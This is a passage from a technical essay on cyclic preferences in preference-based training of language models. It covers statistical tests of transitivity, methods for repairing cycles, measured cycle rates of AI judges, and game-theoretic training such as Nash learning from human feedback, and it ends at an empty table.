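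Keeping only the five most self-consistent students raised agreement between people from 0.24 to 0.39. This suggests that careless answers explain some of the disagreement, but that careful raters still differ, which makes cycles possible when their preferences are pooled by majority. The study couldn't test for such cycles because each sentence had only two translations.

The datasets described in earlier sections don't settle the question either. In most of them, no three responses were all compared with one another. InstructGPT's data was collected as rankings, so one person's answers can't contain a cycle. The rankings in the Habermas Machine data could produce a cycle in the majorities, but five people are too few to show that a larger population would have one.

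Chatbot Arena has far more data per pair, with 1.7 million votes on 130 models, or about 200 votes for each of the 8,385 pairs. But its win rates compare models averaged over whatever visitors asked, not responses to one prompt. If three models rank differently on coding, advice and poetry, their overall win rates can form a cycle even though people rank the responses to every prompt transitively, as in Condorcet's paradox with prompts in place of voters. A clear ranking of the models could also hide cycles among the responses to individual prompts.

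Duan, Li and colleagues (2017) claim in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* that intransitive relations are widespread in real data on elections, social choices and online games. But a cycle in recorded results can arise by chance even when the underlying probabilities are transitive. Their paper opens with an invented example in which player 1 beats player 2 and player 2 beats player 3, each by ten games to five, but player 3 beats player 1 by two games to one. If the true probabilities followed the Bradley–Terry model, with player 1 having a 2/3 chance of beating player 2 and player 2 the same chance of beating player 3, player 1 would beat player 3 with probability 0.8. Player 3 would still win at least two games out of three about 10% of the time.

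Measuring weak transitivity directly would require at least three responses to the same prompt and many independent judgements of each pair, from one annotator or many. Without such data, the high rate of reversals shows only that single labels are noisy, and the lack of visible cycles is no evidence that the choice probabilities are transitive.

### Two directions of testing

The usual test assumes that weak transitivity holds and rejects it only if the data strongly contradict it, so a small or noisy dataset will nearly always pass. For example, the man in an earlier section has choice probabilities that form a cycle, at 0.6 in each pair. After 11 judgements of each pair, his recorded majorities are still transitive 56% of the time, and the test then cannot reject weak transitivity. As Toyoda puts it, failing to reject weak transitivity shows only that the evidence against it is insufficient.

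Bayes factors can provide evidence for weak transitivity as well as against it, but the evidence for it is limited when the alternative is an unrestricted model. If that model treats all sets of choice probabilities as equally likely, weak transitivity holds in three quarters of them for three options, so even perfect data can favour it by a factor of at most 4/3. For five options, the limit is about 8.5.

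Toyoda's test starts from the assumption that the choice probabilities are not transitive, so it can give positive evidence that they are. Under this test, anyone who wants to use scores has to provide that evidence.

### How Toyoda's test works

Suppose people judge each pair n times. For any three options, let x₁ be the share of choices for A over B, x₂ the share for B over C, and x₃ the share for C over A. In a cycle, all three underlying probabilities are on the same side of 1/2. Toyoda measures how far the recorded shares are from this pattern. Moving a share x to 1/2 has a cost of

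D(x) = 2n [x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2 − 2x)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. The cost is 0 when x is 1/2 and rises to 2n ln 2 when x is 0 or 1. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Add the costs of all the shares below 1/2, which is the cost of making the data fit one cycle.
2. Add the costs of all the shares above 1/2, which is the cost of making them fit the opposite cycle.
3. Take the smaller of these two sums, and then the smallest result over all sets of three options.

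If the final number is above 4.23, the test rejects the hypothesis that weak transitivity fails, at the 5% level.

For example, suppose that in 100 comparisons of each pair, people choose A over B 60 times, B over C 60 times and A over C 70 times. The shares choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are then 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. Raising the last share to 1/2 reduces twice the log-likelihood by 16.5, and lowering the first two to 1/2 reduces it by 8.05. The statistic is the smaller reduction, 8.05, which supports weak transitivity. With the same shares from 50 comparisons of each pair, it would be 4.03, just short of the threshold.

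The threshold comes from the hardest case for the test, the coffee drinker who always prefers 9 grams of sugar to 7 but picks at random in the two closer pairs. A small imbalance in either random pair makes her choices look like a ranking. With many comparisons, the statistic has a 1/4 chance of being 0, a 1/2 chance of following a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, and a 1/4 chance of following one with two, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding 4.23.

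The same threshold works for any number of options. The test takes the smallest result over all sets of three options, so if one set violates weak transitivity, the statistic can't exceed that set's result. The drawback is that every set has to exceed the threshold before the test supports transitivity. Toyoda proves that the test detects transitive preferences with near certainty if their distance from any violation is large compared with the square root of (ln m)/n, where m is the number of options.

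### Comparison with an earlier test

Toyoda knows of only one other procedure with a theoretical guarantee for this direction of testing. Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier published it in 2021. It tests each pair separately, combines the results, and requires every choice probability to differ from 1/2 by more than a margin fixed in advance. Toyoda set this margin at 0.04 and simulated both procedures with 3, 10 and 15 options, repeating each simulation 2,000 times.

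When the options included a coffee drinker's three cups, Toyoda's test wrongly declared the preferences transitive about 5% of the time, as intended. The earlier test's error rate rose well above 5% as the number of comparisons increased. A procedure that assumes there are no ties is liable to pick a winner in each random pair. If it picked those winners by chance, it would find a ranking three times out of four.

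The advantage of Toyoda's test is narrower than this suggests. When no probability was close to 1/2 and the choices formed a clear cycle, neither test made any errors. When the preferences were transitive and every majority was 55%, the earlier test detected transitivity more often. Toyoda's test detected it more often when the majorities were 65%, especially with 15 options.

The coffee drinker's violation is also fairly harmless for a reward model. But if she chose 7 grams over 8, and 8 over 9, 50.1% of the time, her choices would form a real cycle. The data would look almost the same, so a test that allowed the harmless violation would usually miss the cycle.

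### How many labels the test needs

The best possible result for a preference dataset is that all the labels for each pair agree and form a ranking. The statistic is then 2n ln 2, or about 1.39 for each label per pair:

| Labels per pair | Statistic with unanimous labels | Chance of wrongly passing the coffee drinker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0% |
| 2 | 2.77 | 0% |
| 3 | 4.16 | 0% |
| 4 | 5.55 | 12% |
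| 5 | 6.93 | 6% |
| 6 | 8.32 | 4% |

If each pair has three or fewer labels, no set of answers can reach 4.23. So a dataset with one label per pair can't support weak transitivity by this test, no matter how large it is or how consistent its labels are.

Four unanimous labels are enough to pass, but they are a bare minimum because the threshold of 4.23 is correct only for large samples. With four labels, the test would pass a coffee drinker 12% of the time, more than twice the intended rate. The rate doesn't fall steadily with more labels, and it rises back to 7% at eight.

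Real labels are also rarely unanimous. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. With four independent labels per pair, the test detects this transitive majority only about 58% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.692, the statistic needs about 53 labels per pair to reach the threshold, even if the recorded shares match the probabilities exactly.

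The test also requires independent labels for every pair. If the same four people rank all the responses, their labels aren't independent. Toyoda leaves datasets with missing pairs or unequal numbers of labels to future work, and nearly all reward modelling data are of this kind. A developer could instead run the test on a small sample of prompts, with many labels for every pair. Four responses to a prompt make six pairs, so 50 labels per pair would take 300 judgements per prompt.

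### Searching with weak transitivity alone

A developer whose data pass the test can use methods that require only weak transitivity. Toyoda cites a 2018 paper by Falahatgar and four colleagues as an example, but warns that weak transitivity may not be enough for some tasks.

A constructed example shows why finding the best option can take so many comparisons. Suppose 100 responses are in an order unknown to the developer. Each response beats the next one 99% of the time and every response after that 50.1% of the time, so the preferences satisfy weak transitivity. The developer would accept any response that no other beats more than 51% of the time, but only the first in the order qualifies.

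Each of the other 99 responses has just one clear superior. To rule out a response, the developer has to find that superior among 99 possible opponents, because all the other comparisons look like ties. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are informative, and the developer can't infer anything from a win over a response that beats many others. The number of pairs to check therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, even though the task doesn't require a full ranking or a decision about near-ties.

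Moderate transitivity makes this case impossible. If each response beats the next 99% of the time, the first must beat all the others at least 99% of the time. The developer can then go through the list once, keeping the winner of each comparison, and find the best response after comparing only 99 pairs a few times each. Strong transitivity implies moderate transitivity, so it allows the same shortcut. Toyoda's test can't justify this shortcut because it supports only weak transitivity. He leaves a similar test of strong transitivity to future research.

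## Treating cycles as errors and repairing them

A developer who finds cycles in a set of comparisons can treat them as mistakes and remove them before training. Supporters of this approach argue that single answers are noisy, that a person who thought carefully would have transitive preferences, and that someone with cyclic preferences can be persuaded to pay for a series of trades that ends where it began. They conclude that the transitive ranking closest to the answers is a better training target than the answers themselves.

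Suppose a rater judges each pair of the three answers about vaccines 20 times. She picks A over B 13 times, B over C 18 times and C over A 11 times, so her recorded majorities form a cycle.

### Mistakes and considered judgements

Noise could easily explain this cycle. If her probability of choosing A over C were 55%, a majority of her 20 answers would still favor C about a quarter of the time. Repeating the questions enough times would remove a cycle caused by noise, but not a cycle in the choice probabilities themselves, which some of Tversky's students probably had.

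Careful thought might remove even a stable cycle. The student who doubted that his rule could make his choices intransitive might have wanted to correct them. But careful thought can also produce a cycle, as it would for a contractor who applied the Hopper instructions exactly.

When a cycle comes from pooling, there may be no mistake to correct, however long each rater has considered her ranking.

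### Leading someone round the cycle

Suppose someone always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and she owns C. A trader offers her B for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent, then C for A and a cent. She accepts each offer and ends up with C again, three cents poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, the online writer niplav suggests that human preferences may be "reliably exploitable" in this way, but doesn't argue for the claim.

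Weak transitivity doesn't prevent the loss if choices are noisy. Suppose someone's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, and she chooses A over B with probability 0.6, B over C with probability 0.6 and A over C with probability 0.692. If the trader repeats each offer until she accepts, and the fee is too small to affect her choices, leading her from A back to A takes 6.6 offers on average. It would take five if her probabilities formed a cycle, with 0.6 at each step, so transitivity slows the trader only a little.

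The money pump also doesn't show how a developer should clean the data, even if it shows something about how an agent should choose. Any strict ranking would protect the trader from the pump if she followed it without error, even one that reversed most of her choices, so the argument gives no reason to prefer the nearest ranking. A reward model already gives each answer one number, so a policy that maximises this reward has a transitive objective even if the labels contain cycles.

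### Reversing the fewest comparisons

One way to repair cycles is to find a ranking that contradicts as few comparisons as possible. If each pair is drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser, a feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles, and a minimum feedback arc set is one with the fewest arrows. Reversing the arrows in a minimum set, instead of removing them, also leaves no cycles.

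In the example, reversing any one of the three arrows is enough, so three rankings are equally near. Counting single answers breaks the tie:

| Ranking | Answers contradicted, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 |
| B, C, A | 24 |
| C, A, B | 34 |

The other three rankings contradict between 26 and 40 answers. The repair therefore chooses A, B, C and reverses the rater's narrow majority for C over A. The ranking that contradicts the fewest answers is called the Kemeny ranking. If every answer had the same chance of being wrong, it would also be the most probable true ranking. That assumption doesn't seem to fit her answers, because the chosen ranking implies that she was wrong on 2 of 20 answers for one pair and 11 of 20 for another.

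Finding a minimum feedback arc set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the number of options. A computer can easily try all 24 orders of four responses or all 40,320 orders of eight, but 20 responses have more than two billion billion orders. The difficulty therefore matters for large datasets, but not for the small groups of responses that developers often compare during training.

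The nearest ranking may also not be unique, and this problem is harder to avoid. niplav wrote a program that tries every order and ran it on seven options with seven recorded preferences, five of which formed a loop. Of the 5,040 possible rankings, 49 tied for nearest. Part of the ambiguity comes from the 14 pairs with no recorded preference, but preference datasets also have many missing pairs. In a random sample of preference graphs on five options, niplav found an average of 21 nearest rankings, and only about one graph in 20 had a single nearest ranking. These random graphs are less orderly than real judgements, so they don't show how common ties usually are in practice.

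### Separating scores from cycles

A second repair changes the margins instead of reversing whole comparisons. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hodge decomposition, which Xiaoye Jiang and three colleagues applied to rankings in 2011. It splits the comparisons into a part that score differences can explain and a cyclic remainder.

Let the margin of A over B be p(A,B) − p(B,A). From the rater's shares of 0.65, 0.9 and 0.55, the margins are 0.3 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A. If scores explained them fully, the margins would add up to zero around the loop, because each score would appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They add up to 1.2. Spreading this equally over the three pairs gives a cyclic part of 0.4 each, and scores explain the rest:

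| Pair | Margin | Explained by scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| B over C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C over A | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |

After the cyclic part is removed, B scores 0.1 above A, and A scores 0.3 above C. The ranking is now B, A, C, which reverses two of the rater's three majorities. The repair that reverses the fewest comparisons gave A, B, C. The best answer differs because that repair keeps as many majorities as possible, while removing the cyclic part keeps the scores as close as possible to the margins.

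The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the margins, so the cyclic part's share of the total measures how much the scores leave out. Here that share is 0.48 out of 0.74, or 65%. In Condorcet's example it is 100%, and all three answers get the same score. The scores come from a least-squares calculation, so this repair is also much easier to compute for large sets.

If some pairs were never compared, there can be a third part, called the harmonic component. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, but nobody compares A with C or B with D. The four preferences form a loop, but every set of three answers is missing a comparison, so no cycle of three is visible. Pokharel and colleagues describe the harmonic component as inconsistency that can't be resolved locally.

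When people compare all pairs equally often, an option's score in the decomposition is its average margin, so the decomposition gives the Borda ranking. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives the same ranking, so a developer who fits a reward model is already making much the same repair. The decomposition also changes data that need no repair. In the earlier example where A narrowly beats both B and C, it still finds a cyclic part and ranks B above A.

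A toy experiment shows the same effect in a neural network. The network learned one utility per option from pairwise choices between items in an ordered list. It recovered the order even when 10% of the choices were random. When some of the choices formed a loop, it kept the rest of the order and gave the options in the loop nearly equal utilities. The Borda result explains why, since three neighbouring options in a loop each beat one of the other two, lose to the other, and have the same results against everything else.

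Nearly equal utilities could mean that the options are hard to tell apart, but they can also come from someone who always makes the same three cyclic choices and so can tell the options apart.

### Asking the rater again

The developer can also show the rater the three answers and her conflicting choices, and let her change a choice, declare a tie or keep all three choices. This adds information that neither calculation can supply. She may say that she misread an answer, or that she judged one pair by accuracy and another by tone.

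Before asking a rater to resolve a conflict, the developer has to find it, which requires comparisons of all three pairs, and most preference data lack them. If the cycle appears only when different raters' answers are pooled, no individual rater has a conflict to resolve. The request may also pressure the rater to produce a ranking, in which case her new answers are transitive because the procedure required it, as with the rankings collected for InstructGPT.

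Cycles are also harder to repair when labelling and training run together, as they did in 2017. If the rater decides that her latest answer is right and an earlier one was wrong, the policy may already have learned from the earlier one. Correcting the label doesn't undo that training, so the developer would have to keep earlier versions of the policy and repeat part of the training.

### How often AI judges produce cycles

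Language models now supply many of the comparisons used in training, a practice called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They can judge every pair in a group of responses, so cycles in their judgments are easier to find than cycles in people's.

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave AI judges four responses to each prompt and counted the prompts with at least one cycle. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) took responses from three models at a time, calculated choice probabilities from the judge's output, and averaged them over both orders of presentation. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports how often three judges gave cyclic verdicts on long answers to questions. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) had six models compare school texts and student essays, and recorded a tie whenever swapping the order changed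 the verdict.

| Study | Judge | Unit | Share with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Four responses | 5.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Four responses | 8.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Three responses | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Three responses | 20.9–22.9% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | Three responses | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | Three responses | 12.2% |
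| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | Three responses | 15.3% |
| Brocai and Becker | Six models | Three texts | 0.0% |

If coin flips decided every comparison, with no ties, 25% of sets of three and 62.5% of sets of four would contain a cycle. GPT-3.5-Turbo was therefore close to chance, while the newer judges in Liu and colleagues' study were far from chance.

The measured rate of cycles depends on the definition as much as on the judge. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a case as circular if A beats B and B beats C but A and C tie, so its rates aren't comparable with those in the table. Brocai and Becker's rule makes cycles rare, because a cycle of three requires six consistent verdicts, one for each order of each pair. In most of the violations they found, as in the coffee drinker's choices, A tied with B and B with C, but the judge consistently preferred one of A and C. This happened in 4% to 29% of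 sets of three.

### Topological Consensus Rewards

Liu and colleagues treat cycles as random errors and remove them during training with a method called Topological Consensus Rewards. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes several responses, and an AI judge compares every pair. Each decided pair becomes an arrow from winner to loser, and ties are left out.
2. A quick procedure puts the responses in order. It moves any response that nothing beats to the front and any that beats nothing to the back. If there are none, it picks the response with the most wins minus losses.
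3. The method deletes every arrow that contradicts this order.
4. Each response's score is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. The method standardises the scores within the group and uses them as rewards.

This approximates a minimum feedback arc set, but deletes arrows instead of reversing them. In a simple cycle of three, each response has one win and one loss, so the choice of which to put first is arbitrary. If A goes first, the procedure deletes the arrow from C to A, and the scores are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. A win rate would have given all three the same reward.

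In the main test, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 user queries with a larger Qwen model as the judge. They ran each method five times and scored the results on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts:

| Source of the reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 49.1 |
| Win rate | 51.6 |
| Deleting comparisons at random to break cycles | 51.6 |
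| Hodge decomposition | 52.5 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 |

The gain over the win rate was 1.3 points, about twice its standard error, and the gain over the Hodge decomposition was well within the noise. With a smaller model and a different training algorithm, the gain over the win rate was 0.6 points. The method had the best average rank across all benchmarks in both settings, so it may help, but there is only weak evidence that removing cycles is the reason.

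Comparing the win rate with the Hodge decomposition adds to the doubt. If the judge decides every pair, the two give the same rewards after standardisation, because an average margin is a rescaled win rate. They should therefore differ only in how they treat ties, yet their scores differ by 0.9 points. Topological Consensus Rewards also gives the same rewards as the win rate in any group without cycles or ties, so any benefit from removing cycles must come from the minority of groups that contain a cycle.

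Liu and colleagues support the method with simulations in which 85% of the deleted comparisons were errors, compared with 20% of all comparisons. But the simulated judges had a true ranking and made independent mistakes, so only mistakes could produce cycles. They were also much noisier than the real judges. Even the most accurate simulated judge was wrong 10% of the time, which would produce a cycle in about 25% of groups of four.

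The judge used in training produced cycles in 6.7% of such groups. If there were no ties and every comparison had the same chance of a random error, this would imply an error rate of about 2%. Yet the judge disagreed with the labelled preference in 14% of the comparisons it decided. The 2% may be too low, because random errors on close pairs cause fewer cycles. Even so, many of the judge's mistakes are probably systematic. Removing cycles can't correct those, because a judge can make systematic mistakes without producing any cycles, for example by always preferring the longer answer.

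*ELSPR* (2025) applies a similar idea at an earlier stage, using graphs of wins and losses to clean a judge's training data.

### Random error or stable intransitivity

A single round of judgements can't show whether its cycles would recur. Pokharel and colleagues distinguish a judge that repeats the same cycle in every run from a noisy judge whose cycles change between runs. A third judge could pick a ranking at random in each run and never produce a cycle, but its rankings would be worthless.

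One study tested three language models on decisions about housing for homeless people and priority in emergency departments. Qwen had the most cycles on three of the four datasets, yet its final rankings were the most consistent between runs on all four. This could be because the same cycles recurred in each run, but rankings can also agree because errors cancel out.

Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew, while in their Bradley–Terry simulations it fell towards zero. This difference isn't evidence against random error, because they formed the smaller sets by drawing cases at random from the full set, which keeps the expected share the same whatever causes the cycles. The share fell in the simulations because new options extended the range of quality, so most pairs became easy to judge.

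Xu and colleagues come closer to an answer because they use the judge's choice probabilities. Position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears, explains many of the cycles. It affected at least one comparison in over 96% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's cases. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even when changing the order never changed the winner. Sampling noise can't explain these cycles, although they may involve near-ties, since a probability of 0.49 counts as a reversal just as 0 does. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most common when the three models being compared were similar in quality. When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the prompts, they found no cycles among 20 models.

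The strongest evidence against pure random error comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026). Seven models compared 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They judged every pair repeatedly, with four wordings of the prompt and in both orders. The researchers then simulated judges whose choice probabilities always increase with the gap between two scores. The models departed from strong transitivity more than the simulated judges in nearly every case, even with the wording and order fixed.

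This rules out less than it may seem to. The simulation relies on an approximation that works best when scores are close together. More importantly, choices can violate strong transitivity and still satisfy weak transitivity, as they did in Tversky and Russo's experiment with rectangles. Chawla and colleagues show one clear cycle, in which a model would sacrifice an athlete rather than an executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But their main test doesn't count such cycles, so it doesn't show how often assigning each option a single score would fail to match the majority choices.

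They propose that each model draws on several consistent rankings, like those of the raters in Condorcet's example. A mixture of up to five rankings usually predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking. But a mixture doesn't explain every case. For Gemma 4 31B, the fitted mixture needed only one ranking of the moral dilemmas, although the test had found more inconsistency there than one ranking with random errors would produce.

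On factual questions, a stable inconsistency can still be a mistake. One DeepSeek model's answers about city populations fit a mixture of rankings in which Denver is third in two and 41st in the most common one. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. The case for imposing transitivity is strongest here because a true ranking exists, but the ranking nearest to the model's answers could still put Denver in the wrong place. For jokes and moral dilemmas, there may be no true ranking, and deleting the comparisons that don't fit may remove a minority view.

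A developer who can't tell whether a cycle is noise can have the judge repeat the three comparisons many times, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. If that costs too much and the cycle is evenly balanced, giving the three answers equal scores is safer than picking an arbitrary winner. This loses a little information if the cycle was noise, but otherwise it avoids training the policy to prefer one answer for no reason.

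## Training on comparisons without assuming transitivity

A developer can also leave the cycles in the data and train the policy to give answers that do well in comparisons with other answers, instead of training it to maximise a score. Paul Christiano describes this approach in *Optimizing with comparisons*, a post on the website Arbital.

### The comparison game

Christiano doesn't think people can make globally consistent judgements about which of two outcomes is better. At most, he hopes their judgements are right in obvious cases and a noisy guide in harder ones. If a rater instead scores each action between 0 and 1, small improvements have to change the score, or the system has no incentive to make them. The scores also have to be consistent across actions, which Christiano points out is harder for a more sensitive rater.

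He starts instead from a function C(A,B) that lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when A is better. Swapping the two answers only changes its sign. The margin from the previous section, p(A,B) − p(B,A), is one such function. Two players each propose an answer. If they propose A and B, the first receives C(A,B) and the second C(B,A), so one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player may pick an answer at random, with probabilities they choose. The game is at an equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing their own probabilities.

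One system can act as both players in the game. The developer samples two answers from the current policy, compares them, and adjusts the policy so that the first does better, treating the second as fixed. If training converges, the result is an equilibrium of the game. Ordinary reward maximisation is the special case where C(A,B) is the difference between two scores, V(A) − V(B), and the best strategy is to propose the answer with the highest V.

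Christiano also states that if the equilibrium sometimes plays an answer x, then no other answer y reliably does better than x, because there is always some plausible answer z against which x does better than y. If y did at least as well as x against every answer the equilibrium plays, and strictly better against at least one, a player could replace x with y and win on average, which can't happen at an equilibrium. The only exception is a y that does exactly as well as x against all of those answers.

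He thinks the equilibrium is the only solution that could be sensible if all we have is comparisons, though he adds that it may still not be sensible. He would accept it for most of the uses he has in mind, even if the comparisons recorded only which answer was better and not by how much.

### Solving the game for a cycle

Suppose p(A,B) = 0.9, p(B,C) = 0.6 and p(C,A) = 0.7. The choice probabilities form a cycle, with margins of 0.8 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A.

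At the equilibrium, each answer must break even against the mixture. B loses to A by 0.8 and beats C by 0.2, so it breaks even only if the mixture contains C four times as often as A. A beats B by 0.8 and loses to C by 0.4, so the mixture must contain C twice as often as B. The equilibrium therefore plays A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. As a check, A's chance of winning against this mixture is

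0.5 × 1/7 + 0.9 × 2/7 + 0.3 × 4/7 = 0.5.

If people compare all pairs equally often, the Borda scores are 1.2 for A, 1.1 for C and 0.7 for B. A Bradley–Terry reward model therefore ranks A first, mostly because A does so well against B. But a policy that always gave A would lose 70% of its comparisons with one that always gave C. No policy can win more than half of its comparisons with the equilibrium mixture.

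All three answers in this example satisfy Christiano's guarantee, so it rules out little. For instance, people prefer C to A, but A does better than C against B. The game also determines how often to play each answer, which depends on the margins. If the payoffs reflected only which answer had the majority, the equilibrium would be to play each answer a third of the time.

### When the majorities form a ranking

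If weak transitivity holds and there are no ties, players in equilibrium always propose the option at the top of the majority ranking. That option beats every other one more than half the time, so a player who always proposes it can't lose on average. Any strategy that sometimes proposes something else loses to it on average, so no other strategy can be part of an equilibrium.

The game's equilibrium therefore matches the majority preference in cases where a reward model doesn't. In the earlier example where A beats both B and C 51% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, the reward model put B first, but the equilibrium always plays A. It also plays the Condorcet winner that a reward model ranked 49th out of 100. Adding near-copies of a losing answer doesn't change the equilibrium, but it could change how a reward model orders two good answers.

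The proof assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, so the other options may form cycles. When there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium is a mixture of options, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery.

Whether this is an improvement depends, as before, on whether A or B is the better answer.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) applied the comparison game to language models. The title refers to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

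They replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and estimates p(A,B) directly. A developer can instruct a language model to say which of two responses is better, then train it further on human comparisons. The estimates need not be transitive. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, each estimate equals the true choice probability for that pair, regardless of which other responses are in the data. A reward model's scores, by contrast, depend on the mix of responses in its training data. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data a preference model will also be less accurate for kinds of responses that are rare in its training data.

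The policy then plays the comparison game, with a penalty for drifting from a reference policy. If the two players use policies π and π′, the first player's payoff is

P(π,π′) − τ KL(π) + τ KL(π′),

where P(π,π′) is the probability that a response from π beats one from π′, KL is the measure of drift in the RLHF penalty, and τ takes the place of β. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium.

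The penalty can change which answer is most probable. In the example with 0.51, 0.51 and 0.99, if the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often and τ is 0.01, the equilibrium plays A about 73% of the time and B about 27%. If τ is above roughly 0.08, B becomes more probable than A. A strong penalty keeps all three answers in use, so an answer does well by beating the average alternative, and B does this better than A. The equilibrium probabilities reliably follow the majority order only when the penalty is weak.

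Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a reward. In the cycle above, a policy that mostly gives A can improve by moving towards C. Once it mostly gives C, it can improve by moving towards B, and then towards A again. With many standard algorithms, only the average of all past policies is guaranteed to approach the equilibrium, and keeping many versions of a large language model takes a lot of storage.

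Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this problem by changing the opponent. Each step works as follows, with a step size η:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy. The blend gives each response a probability proportional to π(A)^(1−ητ) × π_ref(A)^(ητ).
2. Calculate how often each response beats a response drawn from the blend.
3. Multiply each response's probability in the blend by exp(η × its win rate), and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

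The latest policy then provably converges to the equilibrium, without any averaging. After T steps, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the weight of the penalty. With a τ of 0.01, the bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 only after about 800,000 steps. Convergence may be much faster in practice, but the guarantee is weakest when the penalty is small, which is also when the equilibrium most closely follows majority preferences.

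The exact algorithm needs a list of every possible response, which is impractical for a language model. The developer instead samples one response from the policy and one from a blend of the policy and the reference, then uses the preference model to compare them. The reward is the predicted probability that the first response is preferred, minus 1/2 and minus the penalty.

### Results on summaries

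Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used another language model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare the summaries. One baseline used an ordinary reward model.

| Opponent during training | Wins against the reward-model baseline |
|---|---|
| Mostly the current policy, with a little of the reference | 59.8% |
| The current policy only | 48.9% |
| The reference policy only | 14.8% |

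The last row has a fixed opponent, so it doesn't really involve a game. Each response has a single win rate, and the policy again maximises one score per response. Identity preference optimisation, which trains on pairwise preferences against a fixed opponent, does the same. These methods don't assume that the comparisons are transitive, but the score they maximise still ranks the responses.

Munos and colleagues warn against reading the best result as a clear win for the game. The two approaches rely on different learned models, whose quality may differ, and the researchers didn't tune the settings of each method. They present the experiment as a demonstration that the game approach works on a language model.

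The win rates between the trained systems contain a small cycle. The reward-model baseline beat the policy trained only against itself 51.1% of the time. That policy beat a variant with averaged parameters 51.2% of the time, and the variant beat the baseline 51.0% of the time. Margins this small could easily be noise.

### Whether the equilibrium reflects different tastes

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium can reflect a divided population better than a reward model does. In one version of their example, 30% of people prefer B to A, 35% prefer A to C, and 35% prefer C to B. Each group is indifferent within the other two pairs. The majorities form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives A and B a probability of 35% each and C 30%. A reward model scores A slightly higher than the others, so a policy that maximises the reward always chooses A. If the first group were slightly larger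 than the other two, that policy would always choose B instead, while the equilibrium would barely change.

This variety comes from the cycle rather than the disagreement. With only two answers, the equilibrium always plays the one the majority prefers. If 51% of people prefer A, the other 49% never get the answer they want, and if two percentage points of support shift to B, the policy switches completely. So the equilibrium is not, in general, smoother than a reward model. A penalty softens the switch, but it also does so for a policy trained on a reward.

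### Self-play successors

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, list eight later methods that train a policy from preference signals in this way. In one of them, SPPO, the current policy writes several responses to a prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each one beats the others. Training raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to how far its win rate is above 1/2, or lowers it if the win rate is below. The updated policy then writes new responses, and the process repeats.

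Within a round, each response has one number, its win rate against the current policy. Cycles can affect the result only because the opponent changes between rounds. If the policy learns to give A more often, C's win rate rises in the next round.

In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) make this precise for a similar procedure. They start from a function U that measures how strongly people prefer one response to another, such as the log-odds of choosing the first. The first round of their procedure for the penalised game gives the same policy as RLHF with each response's average preference as its reward. The second round adds a correction for whatever that reward can't explain. If the unexplained part is small, later rounds change little, so two rounds capture most of the benefit.

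### A Markov chain over responses

Koriyama and Liang object that the comparison game is pessimistic, because it prepares the policy for an opponent that always finds its weakest point, and there is no such opponent when a person uses a chatbot. They propose instead that the system start with one response and repeatedly replace it with another that people tend to prefer.

If the current response is x, the next one is y with a probability proportional to

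π_ref(y) × exp(U(x,y)),

where U(x,y) is larger when people prefer y to x more strongly. This is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state. After many steps, the probability of each response settles at a fixed value, and these values define the final policy.

For the cycle with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, let U be the log-odds and suppose the reference policy gives the three answers equally often. The table compares the resulting policies when all three methods give the penalty a weight of 1:

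| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
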